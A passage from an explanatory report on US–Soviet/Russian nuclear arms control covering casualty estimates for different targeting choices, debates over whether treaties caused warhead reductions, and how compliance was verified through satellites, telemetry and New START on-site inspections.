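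Silos are mostly in thinly populated country, so an attack on them is the most favourable case for sparing civilians. Many bomber and submarine bases are near towns. The same study found that an attack on Griffiss Air Force Base in New York State would put nearly 200,000 people at risk from the immediate effects alone, and an attack on the submarine base near Charleston, South Carolina, more than 200,000.

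McKinzie and colleagues modelled American attacks on Russia using census data, weather records and public information about Russian bases. They compared a counterforce attack with two attacks on cities, one from a single submarine and one from a single field of land-based missiles.

| American attack on Russia | Warheads | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All parts of the nuclear forces | About 1,300 | 8–12 million |
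| Cities, from one submarine | 192 | 18–54 million |
| Cities, from 150 Minuteman missiles | 150 | 9–56 million |

The low figures for the cities apply if everyone is inside a reinforced-concrete building. The high ones apply if the explosions start fires that merge and burn everything for several kilometres around. An estimate based on blast damage to more ordinary buildings gives 32 to 35 million deaths. All the city figures are for explosions in the air. With ground explosions, fallout would bring the number of dead and injured to nearly 60 million.

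On most of these assumptions, a counterforce attack would kill far fewer people than an attack on cities, even if it used about seven times as many warheads. It would still be one of the worst disasters in history, and the estimate covers only the first attack. Any Russian submarines that survived could fire at American cities.

The threat to cities was also part of the argument about counterforce. Paul Nitze, a former American arms negotiator, feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most American silos with a small part of its force and keep the rest aimed at American cities, leaving a president afraid to retaliate. Leitenberg contrasts this with the view of Herbert Scoville, McGeorge Bundy and others that such an attack would probably fail, and that no Soviet leader could count on the United States not to respond. Both sides of the debate assumed that enough weapons to destroy the cities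 would survive any first strike.

### Whether deep cuts would push planners back towards cities

McKinzie and colleagues calculated that it would take about 1,300 warheads to cover Russia's nuclear forces, but that 51 warheads of 475 kilotons could threaten a quarter of Russia's population. They counted everyone living within nine kilometres of an aim point as threatened. A country with 200 or 300 warheads could therefore threaten that many people but could not cover the nuclear forces. If it wants to be sure of deterring an enemy, it will be drawn to target the population, because it can be sure of destroying those targets.

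During the Cold War, British governments judged their small submarine force largely by whether it could destroy Moscow, and in the 1970s they paid for an expensive upgrade to get its warheads past the interceptors that the ABM Treaty allowed around the city. Opponents of deep American cuts argue that such cuts would leave the United States in the same position, having to choose between threatening civilians and having no believable threat.

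Smaller arsenals do not automatically shift targeting from military sites to cities, because cuts on both sides also shorten the list of military targets. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers, and Russia now has 284. An attack using two warheads per launcher would therefore take 568 warheads instead of 3,236. If the two arsenals shrink together, each side might keep roughly the same ability to attack the other's silos.

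However, targeting depends on which launchers remain. Missile trucks that keep moving and submarines at sea have no fixed aim point. Stability theorists want governments to replace silos with such weapons. The more governments do this, the fewer nuclear forces the other side can aim at, and the larger the share of remaining fixed targets that are bases, factories and cities.

In 2009, Hans Kristensen, Robert Norris and Ivan Oelrich suggested that a much smaller American force could aim less powerful warheads at a short list of large industrial sites away from big cities, such as refineries, steelworks and power stations. The plan would avoid aiming at people, but it would still kill a great many workers and their families, who live near such sites.

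## Whether the treaties caused the reductions

The United States and Russia kept to most of the numerical limits they signed, and both now have far fewer weapons than in 1990. That does not show that the limits caused the reductions, because governments choose which limits to sign and seldom sign ones they expect to break.

### Why compliance proves so little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, set out this problem in reply to scholars who had found that states mostly obey treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. They compared these scholars to a school board member who wants to cut music budgets. She goes to concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and in a district that has cut nothing. She hears equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste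 of money, but the orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier pieces.

What matters about a treaty, on this argument, is its "depth", or how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway:

$$\text{depth} = \text{weapons without the treaty} - \text{weapons the treaty allows}$$

Nobody can observe how many weapons there would have been without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggested using either the number at the time of signing or a projection of the earlier trend instead. The table uses the simpler method, comparing each limit with the forces at about the time the agreement was signed or took effect.

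| Change the limit required or allowed | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (missile launchers) | 0% | +15% |
| INF (missiles of the banned ranges) | −100% | −100% |
| START I (accountable warheads) | −43% | −42% |
| SORT (deployed warheads, upper limit) | −63% | No agreed count |
| New START (accountable warheads) | −14% | +1% |

The method can be misleading. In the SORT row, it credits the treaty with a very deep American cut that President George W. Bush had announced six months before he signed it.

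Downs and colleagues judged the SALT agreements shallow and the INF and START I treaties deeper. They were not sure how much deeper, because the starting figures came from a Soviet political system that was about to disappear. They wrote that one would not measure NATO's effect on Germany by comparing the country's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

They also argued that deeper treaties need stronger threats of retaliation. In their model, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty cutting the tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if a cheat can expect two rounds of retaliation, but even endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. For a military example, they use the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which they describe as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most violations. The nuclear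 treaties fit this pattern loosely, since INF required the most and was the one Russia broke by deploying a banned weapon.

The main reply to the 1996 argument came in a later exchange. Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen* (2005) took up the argument and tried to correct statistically for screening, in which a treaty attracts states that would have behaved the same way without it. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins accepted that states do not join treaties at random, and thought it would be odd if they did. But they answered that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening does not show that the treaty had no effect.

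That exchange concerned a commitment to the International Monetary Fund on currency restrictions, which many countries had accepted at different dates. In nuclear arms control there are only two countries and about seven agreements to compare, far too few for the same statistical methods. The logic of the reply still applies, and here it means looking for specific actions a government took only because of a treaty.

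### The 1991 initiatives

Starting in 1991, both countries also withdrew, without negotiating, thousands of weapons that no treaty covered, most of them tactical.

Some American officials already wanted to get rid of part of the tactical arsenal. *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, Corin's report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a study that General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered from his staff. The study recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells because they were expensive and trouble-prone, and because accurate conventional weapons could do most of the same jobs. The Pentagon's policy staff objected strongly.

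In August 1991 Soviet officials tried to overthrow Gorbachev. During the coup attempt American intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet missile forces, and President George H. W. Bush began to worry about who would control the smaller nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. He asked for proposals in early September and announced them on television on September 27. Gorbachev replied eight days later.

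| Weapons | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all |
| Nuclear mines | Already retired | Destroy all |
| Weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Remove all; destroy some and store the rest | Remove all; destroy some and store the rest |
| Anti-aircraft missile warheads | No pledge | Remove all; destroy some and store the rest |
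| Long-range forces | Take bombers and 450 old missiles off alert; cancel two mobile missile programmes | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert; go down to 5,000 accountable warheads, not START I's 6,000 |

Bush kept the bombs for fighter aircraft. Some of what Gorbachev offered had already happened, since his 503 missiles included some that were no longer in service, according to a CIA paper from that October published by The Black Vault. The National Security Archive (2016) points out that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed the pledges for Russia and added a few of his own.

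Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, call such steps reciprocal unilateral measures and distinguish several kinds. In tit-for-tat, a government takes one step and waits for its rival to match it before taking another. Bush's method was closer to GRIT, in which a government announces a series of steps, invites its rival to follow, and goes ahead for a while even if the rival does not. Bush said he would carry out his withdrawals whatever Moscow did.

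The withdrawals were quicker than the cuts under START I, which took 19 years from the opening of talks to the last required cut. American crews took the bombers and missiles off alert within days. Corin writes that by July 1992 the United States had removed all its tactical weapons from South Korea and all except aircraft bombs from Europe. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2002) gives a later date, the end of 1993, for Europe and the fleet. Russia brought its tactical weapons home from other countries by the spring of 1992 and took them off its ships by the end of 1993, though some army and air force units kept theirs until 1996 or 1997.

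Destroying the warheads took longer. The Pantex plant could dismantle only a limited number each year, and the Congressional Research Service thought Russia might dismantle no more than a few hundred a year. The United States put its nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles into storage, and Bush said they could go back to sea if necessary.

Corin estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons, the largest reduction to that date. The figure is uncertain because neither government gave the other a list, announced movements or admitted inspectors. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from 15,000 to 21,700. Even the American figures are inconsistent. The United States was supposed to have 850 Lance missile warheads, but by 1997 it had dismantled 1,170.

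In an assessment of November 1991, excerpted by the Center for History and New Media, the CIA calculated that Gorbachev's pledges would eliminate almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads, but doubted that he could carry them out. An outside estimate for 2001 put the remaining Russian tactical arsenal at 3,590 warheads, a fall of at least 76 per cent. That is consistent with Russia having kept the pledges, but does not independently confirm it, because outside researchers relied partly on Russian officials' statements that they were keeping them.

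The vagueness caused trouble in 2001, when American newspapers reported that satellites had detected Russia moving tactical weapons into Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic between Poland and Lithuania. Russia denied it. Even if the reports were right, it was hard to say that Russia had broken Gorbachev's promise to move weapons from deployment sites to storage sites, because he had never said which kind Kaliningrad was.

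### Weapons inside and outside the treaties

Tactical weapons, which the treaties left out, fell further than the strategic weapons the treaties covered. This suggests that the treaties were not the main cause of the reductions.

| Warheads, including stored ones where known | 1990–91 | 2001 | January 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tactical | 7,165 | 1,670 | 200 | 97% |
| US strategic | 11,974 | 8,309 | 3,500 | 71% |
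| Soviet/Russian tactical | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 | 1,794 | 88–92% |
| Soviet/Russian strategic | 11,320 | – | 2,606 | 77% |

In the first ten years American tactical weapons fell by 77 per cent and strategic ones by 31 per cent. The total American stockpile also fell. Reif and Sahay (2013), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Reduce the Bombs*, credit the first President Bush with cutting it from 22,217 warheads to 11,511 and the second with roughly halving it again. No treaty required either of these stockpile cuts.

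This is strong evidence that large reductions do not need a treaty, but weaker evidence that treaties do nothing, because tactical weapons were easier to give up. Artillery shells in West Germany had been meant for use against Soviet troops who were going home, and both governments feared theft.

Britain and France also made large cuts without a treaty. Britain had roughly 500 warheads in the 1970s. It retired its last aircraft bombs in 1998, which left submarines as its only nuclear force, and in 2010 it promised to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads. France closed its 18 missile silos on the Plateau d'Albion in 1996 and scrapped its short-range Hadès missiles. In 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy announced a further cut to fewer than 300 warheads, half the French maximum during the Cold War. The French cuts have mostly held. Britain never reached 180, and in 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260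 in a policy paper. Because no treaty set the limit, Britain did not have to withdraw from one or give notice.

### How a national decision became a treaty

George W. Bush came to office wanting to cut long-range weapons without a treaty. He thought negotiations belonged to the Cold War, and his officials complained that negotiations were slow and left the United States unable to adjust its forces. On 13 November 2001, alongside President Putin in Washington, he announced that the United States would cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years. He said "we don't need arms control negotiations" to make a significant cut.

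Putin welcomed the number but wanted a treaty with verification. Negotiating with Washington as an equal was one of the few signs of superpower status Russia had left, and Russian officials also worried that the United States could redeploy the warheads it removed. According to Reif and Sahay, Secretary of State Colin Powell and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee persuaded Bush to agree. The resulting treaty, SORT, ran to about three pages, whereas the START I documents fill 290. It contained Bush's own numbers, did not require either side to destroy anything, and allowed withdrawal with 90 days' notice. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told senators that the United States would have made the cuts "regardless of what Russia did with its arsenal".

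SORT did not cause the American cut, but the cut depended more on earlier treaties than Rumsfeld implied. The cut included retiring the 50 MX missiles, taking four Trident submarines out of the nuclear force, and leaving one warhead on each Minuteman. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon had approved all three steps in 1994 as part of a force designed to comply with START II.

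Congress prevented the armed forces from carrying out these plans. Starting with the 1998 budget, it refused to pay for reductions below START I levels until START II took effect, hoping to give the Russian parliament a reason to ratify. It lifted the ban for the 2002 budget. For several years, the United States therefore kept weapons in service that the Pentagon was ready to retire, because START II had not taken effect.

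### The other causes

The end of the Cold War is the strongest candidate for the main cause of the reductions. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, compares this explanation with the popular view that President Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviet Union to accept cuts. The START talks made no progress while American defence spending rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986, and Soviet negotiators walked out in 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Europe. Agreement came after Gorbachev, who wanted to reform the Soviet Union, took power in 1985. Woolf concludes that this political change mattered at least as much as the build-up. The negotiating times fit her view. START I took nine years to negotiate, while START II, which would have halved the permitted warheads again, took less than one.

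The Soviet collapse and a shortage of money explain much of the Russian decline. In 1998 Bunn and Holloway expected Russia to go below START I's limits for budgetary reasons even if its parliament rejected START II. By 2002 many specialists predicted that Russia would have only 1,000 to 1,500 strategic warheads at the end of the decade. In February 2011 Russia declared 1,461 warheads on its missiles, near the top of that range.

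The effect of ageing weapons is harder to separate from that of the treaties, because negotiators took ageing into account. In 1997 the two governments moved START II's deadline from the beginning of 2003 to the end of 2007, by which time many old Russian missiles would be worn out. This let Putin tell parliament that Russia would not have to scrap any weapons before their service lives ended, an argument that reportedly won votes. The case closely matches what Downs and colleagues described, in which a government accepts a limit after it has been adjusted to the government's existing plans.

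Better accuracy reduced the number of warheads that planners needed for a given target. One warhead with a 90 per cent chance of destroying a target does nearly as well as four with a 50 per cent chance each. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and fell by about 9,000 before 1990, by which time only the INF treaty had eliminated any weapons. During those years the armed forces often replaced large numbers of old weapons with fewer new ones. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The number of American strategic warheads increased in the 1970s as missiles became more accurate, partly because accurate missiles could attack silos that planners would otherwise have left alone.

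### What the treaties added

Some decisions are hard to explain without a treaty. The United States disabled submarine missile tubes and B-52s to comply with New START, though neither step had a military purpose. In the mid-1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each stopped two missiles short of a SALT II ceiling, which budgets and ageing equipment would not normally lead two rival forces to do.

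A treaty's upper limit can also come to serve as a minimum. Congress treated START I's limits that way in the late 1990s, and something similar happened in 2013. President Obama, with the support of his military commanders, proposed going up to a third below New START's limit of 1,550 warheads, to about 1,030. Twenty-four Republican senators insisted that he could do so only through a treaty, and Russia did not want one. The United States stayed near the limit. Supporters of treaties seldom count this as a drawback, but it may have kept several hundred warheads deployed.

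Treaties also made cuts harder to reverse. START I required both sides to dig up or blow up a silo to a depth of eight metres. If the United States converted an old missile submarine to another use, it had to cut out the section with the launch tubes or keep counting the submarine's warheads. The 1991 pledges had no such rules. Cuts to mounted warheads were easier to reverse because the START treaties let both countries store the warheads they removed. Cost and delay, as well as habit, partly explain the restraint since February 2026.

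Unverified promises have a mixed record. The 1991 pledges seem to have been the most successful, although nobody outside Russia can be sure. Reagan dropped the American promise to observe SALT II when he judged that Moscow was not keeping its side. Russia's promise not to be the first to deploy intermediate-range missiles after 2019 formally stood for six years, but NATO governments thought it was false from the start. The legally binding INF Treaty did not stop Russia from building the 9M729 either, but it defined what counted as a violation, so the allies could eventually agree that Russia had committed one. They had no such standard for judging Russia's conduct in Kaliningrad.

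### Why agreements and upheaval come together

Treaties and cuts may also have a common cause. Vaynman (2026) studies when rivals agree to limit their arms. She catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only a little more than the number of wars between states. Her cases include the United States and the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Egypt.

Her answer in *Enemies in Agreement* is that political upheaval inside one country makes agreements more likely, because it makes the other country less sure what to expect. By uncertainty she means something precise. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat has a firm belief, and so does one that is only 10 per cent sure. The greatest uncertainty is at 50 per cent. Starting from either firm belief, a new leader or public unrest can move a government towards the middle, with different results:

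- Governments that had trusted each other to show restraint informally now want something in writing. They "hedge" with a lightly monitored agreement.
- Governments that had expected cheating, and so had signed nothing, now see some chance that a deal would work. They take the risk, but only with intensive monitoring.

Vaynman uses the INF Treaty as an example of leaders risking an agreement despite doubts about the other side. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel to discuss verification, and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been asking how the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican losses in Congress would affect Reagan. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped to produce the treaty.

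Her theory bears on the question in two ways, although she does not try to show that arms control works. If governments sign while they are unsure whether the other side will comply, later compliance is more informative than Downs and colleagues allowed. But the upheaval that makes a treaty possible can also shrink the arsenals directly, as it did in Moscow between 1985 and 1993. Cuts will therefore follow a treaty signed at such a time whether or not the treaty causes them.

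The 1991 initiatives fit only half of the theory. The coup made action possible, as the theory predicts, but the two presidents skipped monitoring because they were in a hurry. Upheaval is also common. The United States changes presidents every four or eight years, usually without signing an arms control agreement, so support for the theory depends on comparing the upheavals that led to agreements with the many that did not.

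### Which "what ifs" can be tested

Some counterfactual questions have partial answers, because treaties have failed or ended while other conditions stayed much the same.

START II is the most useful case because it never took effect, at a time when the Cold War was over and both countries had few reasons to keep large forces. The United States still went down to one warhead on each land-based missile and Russia did not, so the treaty would probably have changed Russian forces much more than American ones. The comparison is imperfect because Russia refused to let START II take effect partly over the missile defence dispute, and that dispute also gave Russia a reason to keep more warheads.

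Another way to test whether a treaty limited weapons is to look at what happened after it ended. The United States fired a ground-launched Tomahawk sixteen days after the INF Treaty lapsed, and began installing missile interceptors in Alaska within a few years of leaving the ABM Treaty. Those two treaties had clearly been restraining US weapons programs. The end of the SALT II limits in 1986 made less difference. The United States soon exceeded the combined ceiling on multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with cruise missiles by arming more bombers. But over the next three years it reduced its multiple-warhead missiles, and the Soviet Union reduced its land-based ones.

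Another test is whether a limit required any change when it took effect. New START did not require Russia to reduce its number of warheads, so it cannot have caused the earlier Russian decline, though it may have prevented a later increase.

The larger questions cannot be tested this way. Nobody can find out how many weapons the Soviet Union would have kept if it had survived, or whether planners in the 1970s would have built still more without the information that SALT gave them. Nor can anyone test claims that American weapons programmes led Moscow to negotiate. Woolf notes that nobody can rerun the ABM talks with the United States seeking limits on missile defences before funding any of its own.

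## How compliance was checked

A limit on missiles or warheads is of little use unless each government can check whether the other is keeping to it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and other sensors, which they could use without each other's permission. By 2011 the United States and Russia were sending inspectors to count the warheads on each other's missiles.

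### Satellites and missile test data

In SALT I and the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" (satellites, radars and other sensors) or deliberately hide things from them. The negotiators never defined the term. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, explain that the vagueness protected intelligence sources and left each side unsure how much the other could see. The ban on interference and deliberate concealment lasted through New START.

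Satellites are very good at finding silos. A Minuteman silo is about 24 metres deep and nearly 8 metres across, so digging one brings up about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021 private researchers using commercial images found hundreds of new Chinese silos within two months. Government satellites take more detailed pictures. When President Trump posted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch in 2019, amateurs traced it to an American satellite that could evidently show details 10 cm across.

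Governments also intercepted telemetry, the measurements a missile radios back to its builders during a test flight. From these signals, a rival can learn how much weight the missile lifts and how many warheads it releases. SALT II counted missiles by what each type had done in tests, so the United States strongly objected when the Soviet Union encrypted its telemetry. START I required both sides to share nearly all telemetry. New START did not limit new types of missile, and it required the two sides to exchange telemetry on only up to five launches each per year.

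### Lists, notices and watched destruction

American negotiators had asked for inspections on Soviet soil for more than 30 years before Moscow agreed to them on any scale. A 1986 European agreement let small teams of officers observe large military exercises, which they did five times in 1987. The INF Treaty gave the two countries the right to more than 340 inspections in its first full year, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history.

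The American and Soviet governments first declared what weapons they had and where, so that inspectors had something to check. The INF lists covered 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. A declared list makes cheating riskier, because an inspector who finds one missile in the wrong place has found a violation without counting all the others.

Under New START, the governments updated their lists twice a year, giving the number of warheads on land-based missiles, on submarine missiles and at each base. Each missile and bomber carried a permanent code that inspectors could read.

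Between updates, each side had to notify the other when a missile moved or changed status. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) explains why these notices mattered for counting warheads. When a Russian submarine went in for long maintenance, crews removed its missiles, and American analysts learned from the notice that the deployed total had fallen, which they could not have learned from satellites alone.

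Each side also watched the other destroy weapons. In May 1991 an American naval captain and a Soviet colonel signed the report on the last SS-20 at Kapustin Yar, a Soviet missile range. Under START I the owner gave 30 days' notice, and *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis* notes that crews had to remove the re-entry vehicles before the inspectors came. A re-entry vehicle is a cone that holds one warhead and protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. The inspectors therefore saw the missile destroyed but not what happened to its warheads. For bombers, New START mostly went back to checking by satellite, so crews cut up the aircraft and left the pieces in the open for at least 60 days.

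### Monitors at the factory gates

The INF Treaty let each country station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants to check that it was not building new missiles to replace those it destroyed. The American inspectors went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, and the Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. They watched the gates day and night and patrolled the fence. The treaty allowed this for at least three years and at most thirteen.

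START I kept permanent monitors at plants that assembled mobile long-range missiles, but New START did not. It instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk plant and to report its arrival, so that American satellites could follow it.

Critics thought New START's verification was a poor replacement for START I's. The Heritage Foundation's *Potemkin Village Verification* listed twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition under START I and argued that only two of that treaty's main verification provisions survived more or less intact. The number of inspections also fell, from 28 a year to 18, though the comparison is a little unfair because one New START visit could do several jobs that START I had split among different kinds of visit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* also points out that New START inspectors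 checked the number of warheads declared for a particular missile, whereas START I inspectors could only confirm that it carried no more than the maximum for its type.

### A New START warhead inspection

Each country had a quota of 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One", at working bases for missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight were "Type Two", at places that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges, or at sites the owner said it had closed.

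The Americans made their first visit in April 2011, to a base for SS-19 missiles. That August, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot* reports, ten Russians inspected the Minuteman base at Minot in North Dakota, which had 24 hours' notice. An American inspection of a Russian silo base went like this:

1. The team studied the Russian data and gathered at an American base in Germany or Japan, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *New START Inspection & Escort 101*. It then flew to an agreed entry point, such as Ulan-Ude in eastern Siberia. At least two of the inspectors had to speak Russian.
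2. Within four hours of landing, the team leader told the Russian escorts in writing which base the team would inspect. Until then the Russians did not know.
3. The base had an hour to stop moving missiles and other items covered by the treaty. At bases for truck-mounted missiles, Russian crews often had time to drive launchers out of the gate, as American inspectors noticed.
4. The escorts had to get the team to the base within 24 hours, under the rules in the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*.
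5. The Russians declared how many re-entry vehicles were on every deployed missile at the base. Only then did the Americans choose one missile.
6. A Russian crew opened the silo and exposed the missile's front end, or lifted the front end off and drove it to another building while the inspectors kept it in sight. A soft or hard cover hid the re-entry vehicles, and the inspectors counted the bumps.
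7. If the Russians said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with an agreed radiation detector.
8. Both team leaders signed a report, which could include complaints that they had not resolved.

The order of the fifth step is clever because the Russians had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one the Americans would open.

One missile is a tiny sample, but the samples add up. If a country has overloaded a fraction *f* of its missiles and inspectors choose *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

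$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If one missile in ten is overloaded, a year's ten inspections have a 65 per cent chance of finding one. If only one in fifty is overloaded, the chance is 18 per cent in a year and 64 per cent over five years. The actual chances were somewhat lower, because some Type One inspections took place at bomber bases. Large-scale cheating was therefore likely to be found, but a small excess could easily have gone unnoticed for a while.

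### Why the treaties counted large objects

No treaty limited stored warheads, because they are harder to verify than warheads on missiles. A missile has a limited number of places for warheads, and both sides accept that each bump under the cover over the re-entry vehicles is a warhead, so inspectors can count them without seeing them. Stored warheads are small enough to fit in a van, and a government could keep them in any guarded building. Inspectors would need access to many more places, and they would have to look closely enough to tell a real warhead from a dummy, which could reveal how the warhead works.

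Counting warheads by the bumps under a missile's cover caused disputes. Russian inspectors objected to the hard covers the US Navy used on Trident II missiles because they suspected the covers could be hiding more than eight warheads on a missile.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because inspectors sent to check compliance would also learn other things, such as where to aim in a war. Arming is expensive, so both sides would usually gain by agreeing to do less of it. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but Coe and Vaynman think it is incomplete, since a government could ease that fear by letting its rival's inspectors go anywhere.

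In their model, one country is tempted to arm in secret and the other watches. Leaving out the discount the model applies to future gains, the first country will keep its promise if:

$$[\lambda + \tau(1 - \lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the cheating state loses if the deal collapses, *G* is what it would gain from the new weapons, and *k* is what they cost. The cheating state loses *S* if it succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious, or if it fails and the rival detects the effort.

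Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 20 and *k* is 1. If λ is 0.3, the rival needs a 29 per cent chance of detecting the effort. If λ rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the rival needs an 80 per cent chance. A country that can arm faster therefore has to be monitored more closely.

That sets a minimum for monitoring. The maximum is the point at which the watching country has learned so much that it would do better to attack, or to build weapons of its own, than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, there would be no maximum, and in the model a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

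Coe and Vaynman note that a ceiling of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. The SALT and START ceilings were in the thousands, which helps explain why the two countries could accept imperfect checks.

### Where the theory fits and where it strains

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on negotiations from three periods.

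| Negotiation | Could the rivals detect cheating from outside? | Did inspections look safe enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | Not needed | Treaties without inspectors |
| Armies and air forces, 1920s and 1930s | No | No | No agreement |
| Freeze on nuclear delivery vehicles, 1964 | No | No | No agreement |
| SALT I | Yes, by satellite | Not needed | Agreement without inspectors |
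| INF, 1980–83 | No | No | No agreement |
| INF, 1985–87 | No | Yes | Treaty with inspectors |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | No | War |

Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, but aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, so limits on air forces needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit them. Its naval staff warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level" and that the country was safe only as long as this stayed secret.

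Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its own people on the inspection teams. The office that hid his weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without also learning about the bodyguard.

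The INF talks are the closest thing to an experiment, because the inspection demands changed while the two sides and the missiles stayed the same. In the first round the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised that this would give Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories, and decided that they could not accept that. In the second round they asked for permanent access to a single production plant, with a sensor at its gate that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there.

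The same case exposes a weakness in the theory. Soviet objections faded partly because the political leaders concluded, after Gorbachev took power, that the armed forces were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. If a new leader who wants an agreement also worries less about inspections, that change in attitude may be a result of the politics rather than the cause of the treaty. Coe and Vaynman measure the danger of inspections largely by what officials said about it, so their evidence cannot fully separate these two explanations.

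The Iraqi case also assumes that the United States would have left Saddam in power if it had been sure he was disarmed. Perhaps it would have, but its efforts to overthrow him suggest other motives. And the theory is better at explaining why rivals sign agreements than why the agreements last. The naval treaties of the 1920s collapsed after politics changed in Germany and Japan, even though battleships were as easy to see as before.

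Coe and Vaynman suggest that agreements would be easier with better sensors, or with a neutral inspectorate that reported only whether a country was complying. The inspectorate would have to be secure against penetration by either side, and the teams in Iraq did not meet that standard.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

Detailed measurements of the radiation from a warhead's plutonium or uranium would confirm that the warhead is real, but they would also reveal secrets about its design. One solution physicists have tried is an "information barrier", a sealed detector and computer that take the measurements and show the inspector only a green or red light.

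The computer can check for a few general properties, such as whether an object holds more than a certain mass of weapon-grade plutonium. It can also compare the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The first method is easier to fool, and the second requires the inspectors to be sure the reference warhead is genuine. They might choose one at random from a deployed missile. Either way, both governments have to trust the same computer. The host worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a green light.

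In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do without the secret computer. Inspectors would fire neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors that count how many get through. If a genuine warhead would add *c* counts to a particular detector, the host secretly loads the detector beforehand with *N* − *c*. After the test it shows:

$$(N - c) + c = N$$

If the warhead is genuine, every detector therefore shows *N*, apart from random variation. The inspector already knew *N* and so learns nothing about *c*. If the warhead is fake, some detectors would read too high or too low. To stop the host from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the one under test. A host who had prepared one set for a fake would have a 50% chance of being caught each time.

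Researchers at Princeton showed in 2016 that the principle works, using patterns of metal cubes in place of warheads. American, Russian and international experts had built prototypes of the simpler information barriers in the late 1990s, but that project ended in 2002 without any government using them in a treaty. New START's radiation test was much easier, since it only had to show that an object was not nuclear.

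Morić and Korda report that the US agency responsible for warheads had planned to add more intrusive methods in a successor to New START, including neutron and gamma-ray detectors and tamper-proof seals. It was also considering devices that detect high explosives. The seals matter because an owner could otherwise swap a warhead after inspectors had confirmed it. None of these methods helps find undeclared warheads, which a treaty on stockpiles would also have to address.

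### What the checks found

On-site inspectors rarely caught anyone breaking a treaty. This may be because inspections deterred cheating, or because neither side wanted to cheat at the places inspectors could visit. Morić and Korda think a government's refusal to cooperate or explain itself is a better warning sign than inspectors' findings.

The two best-known violations came to light without inspections. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down. The other violation involved the 9M729 cruise missile, which Russia began testing in 2008. American intelligence detected the tests, but inspectors had no right to investigate on site because INF inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

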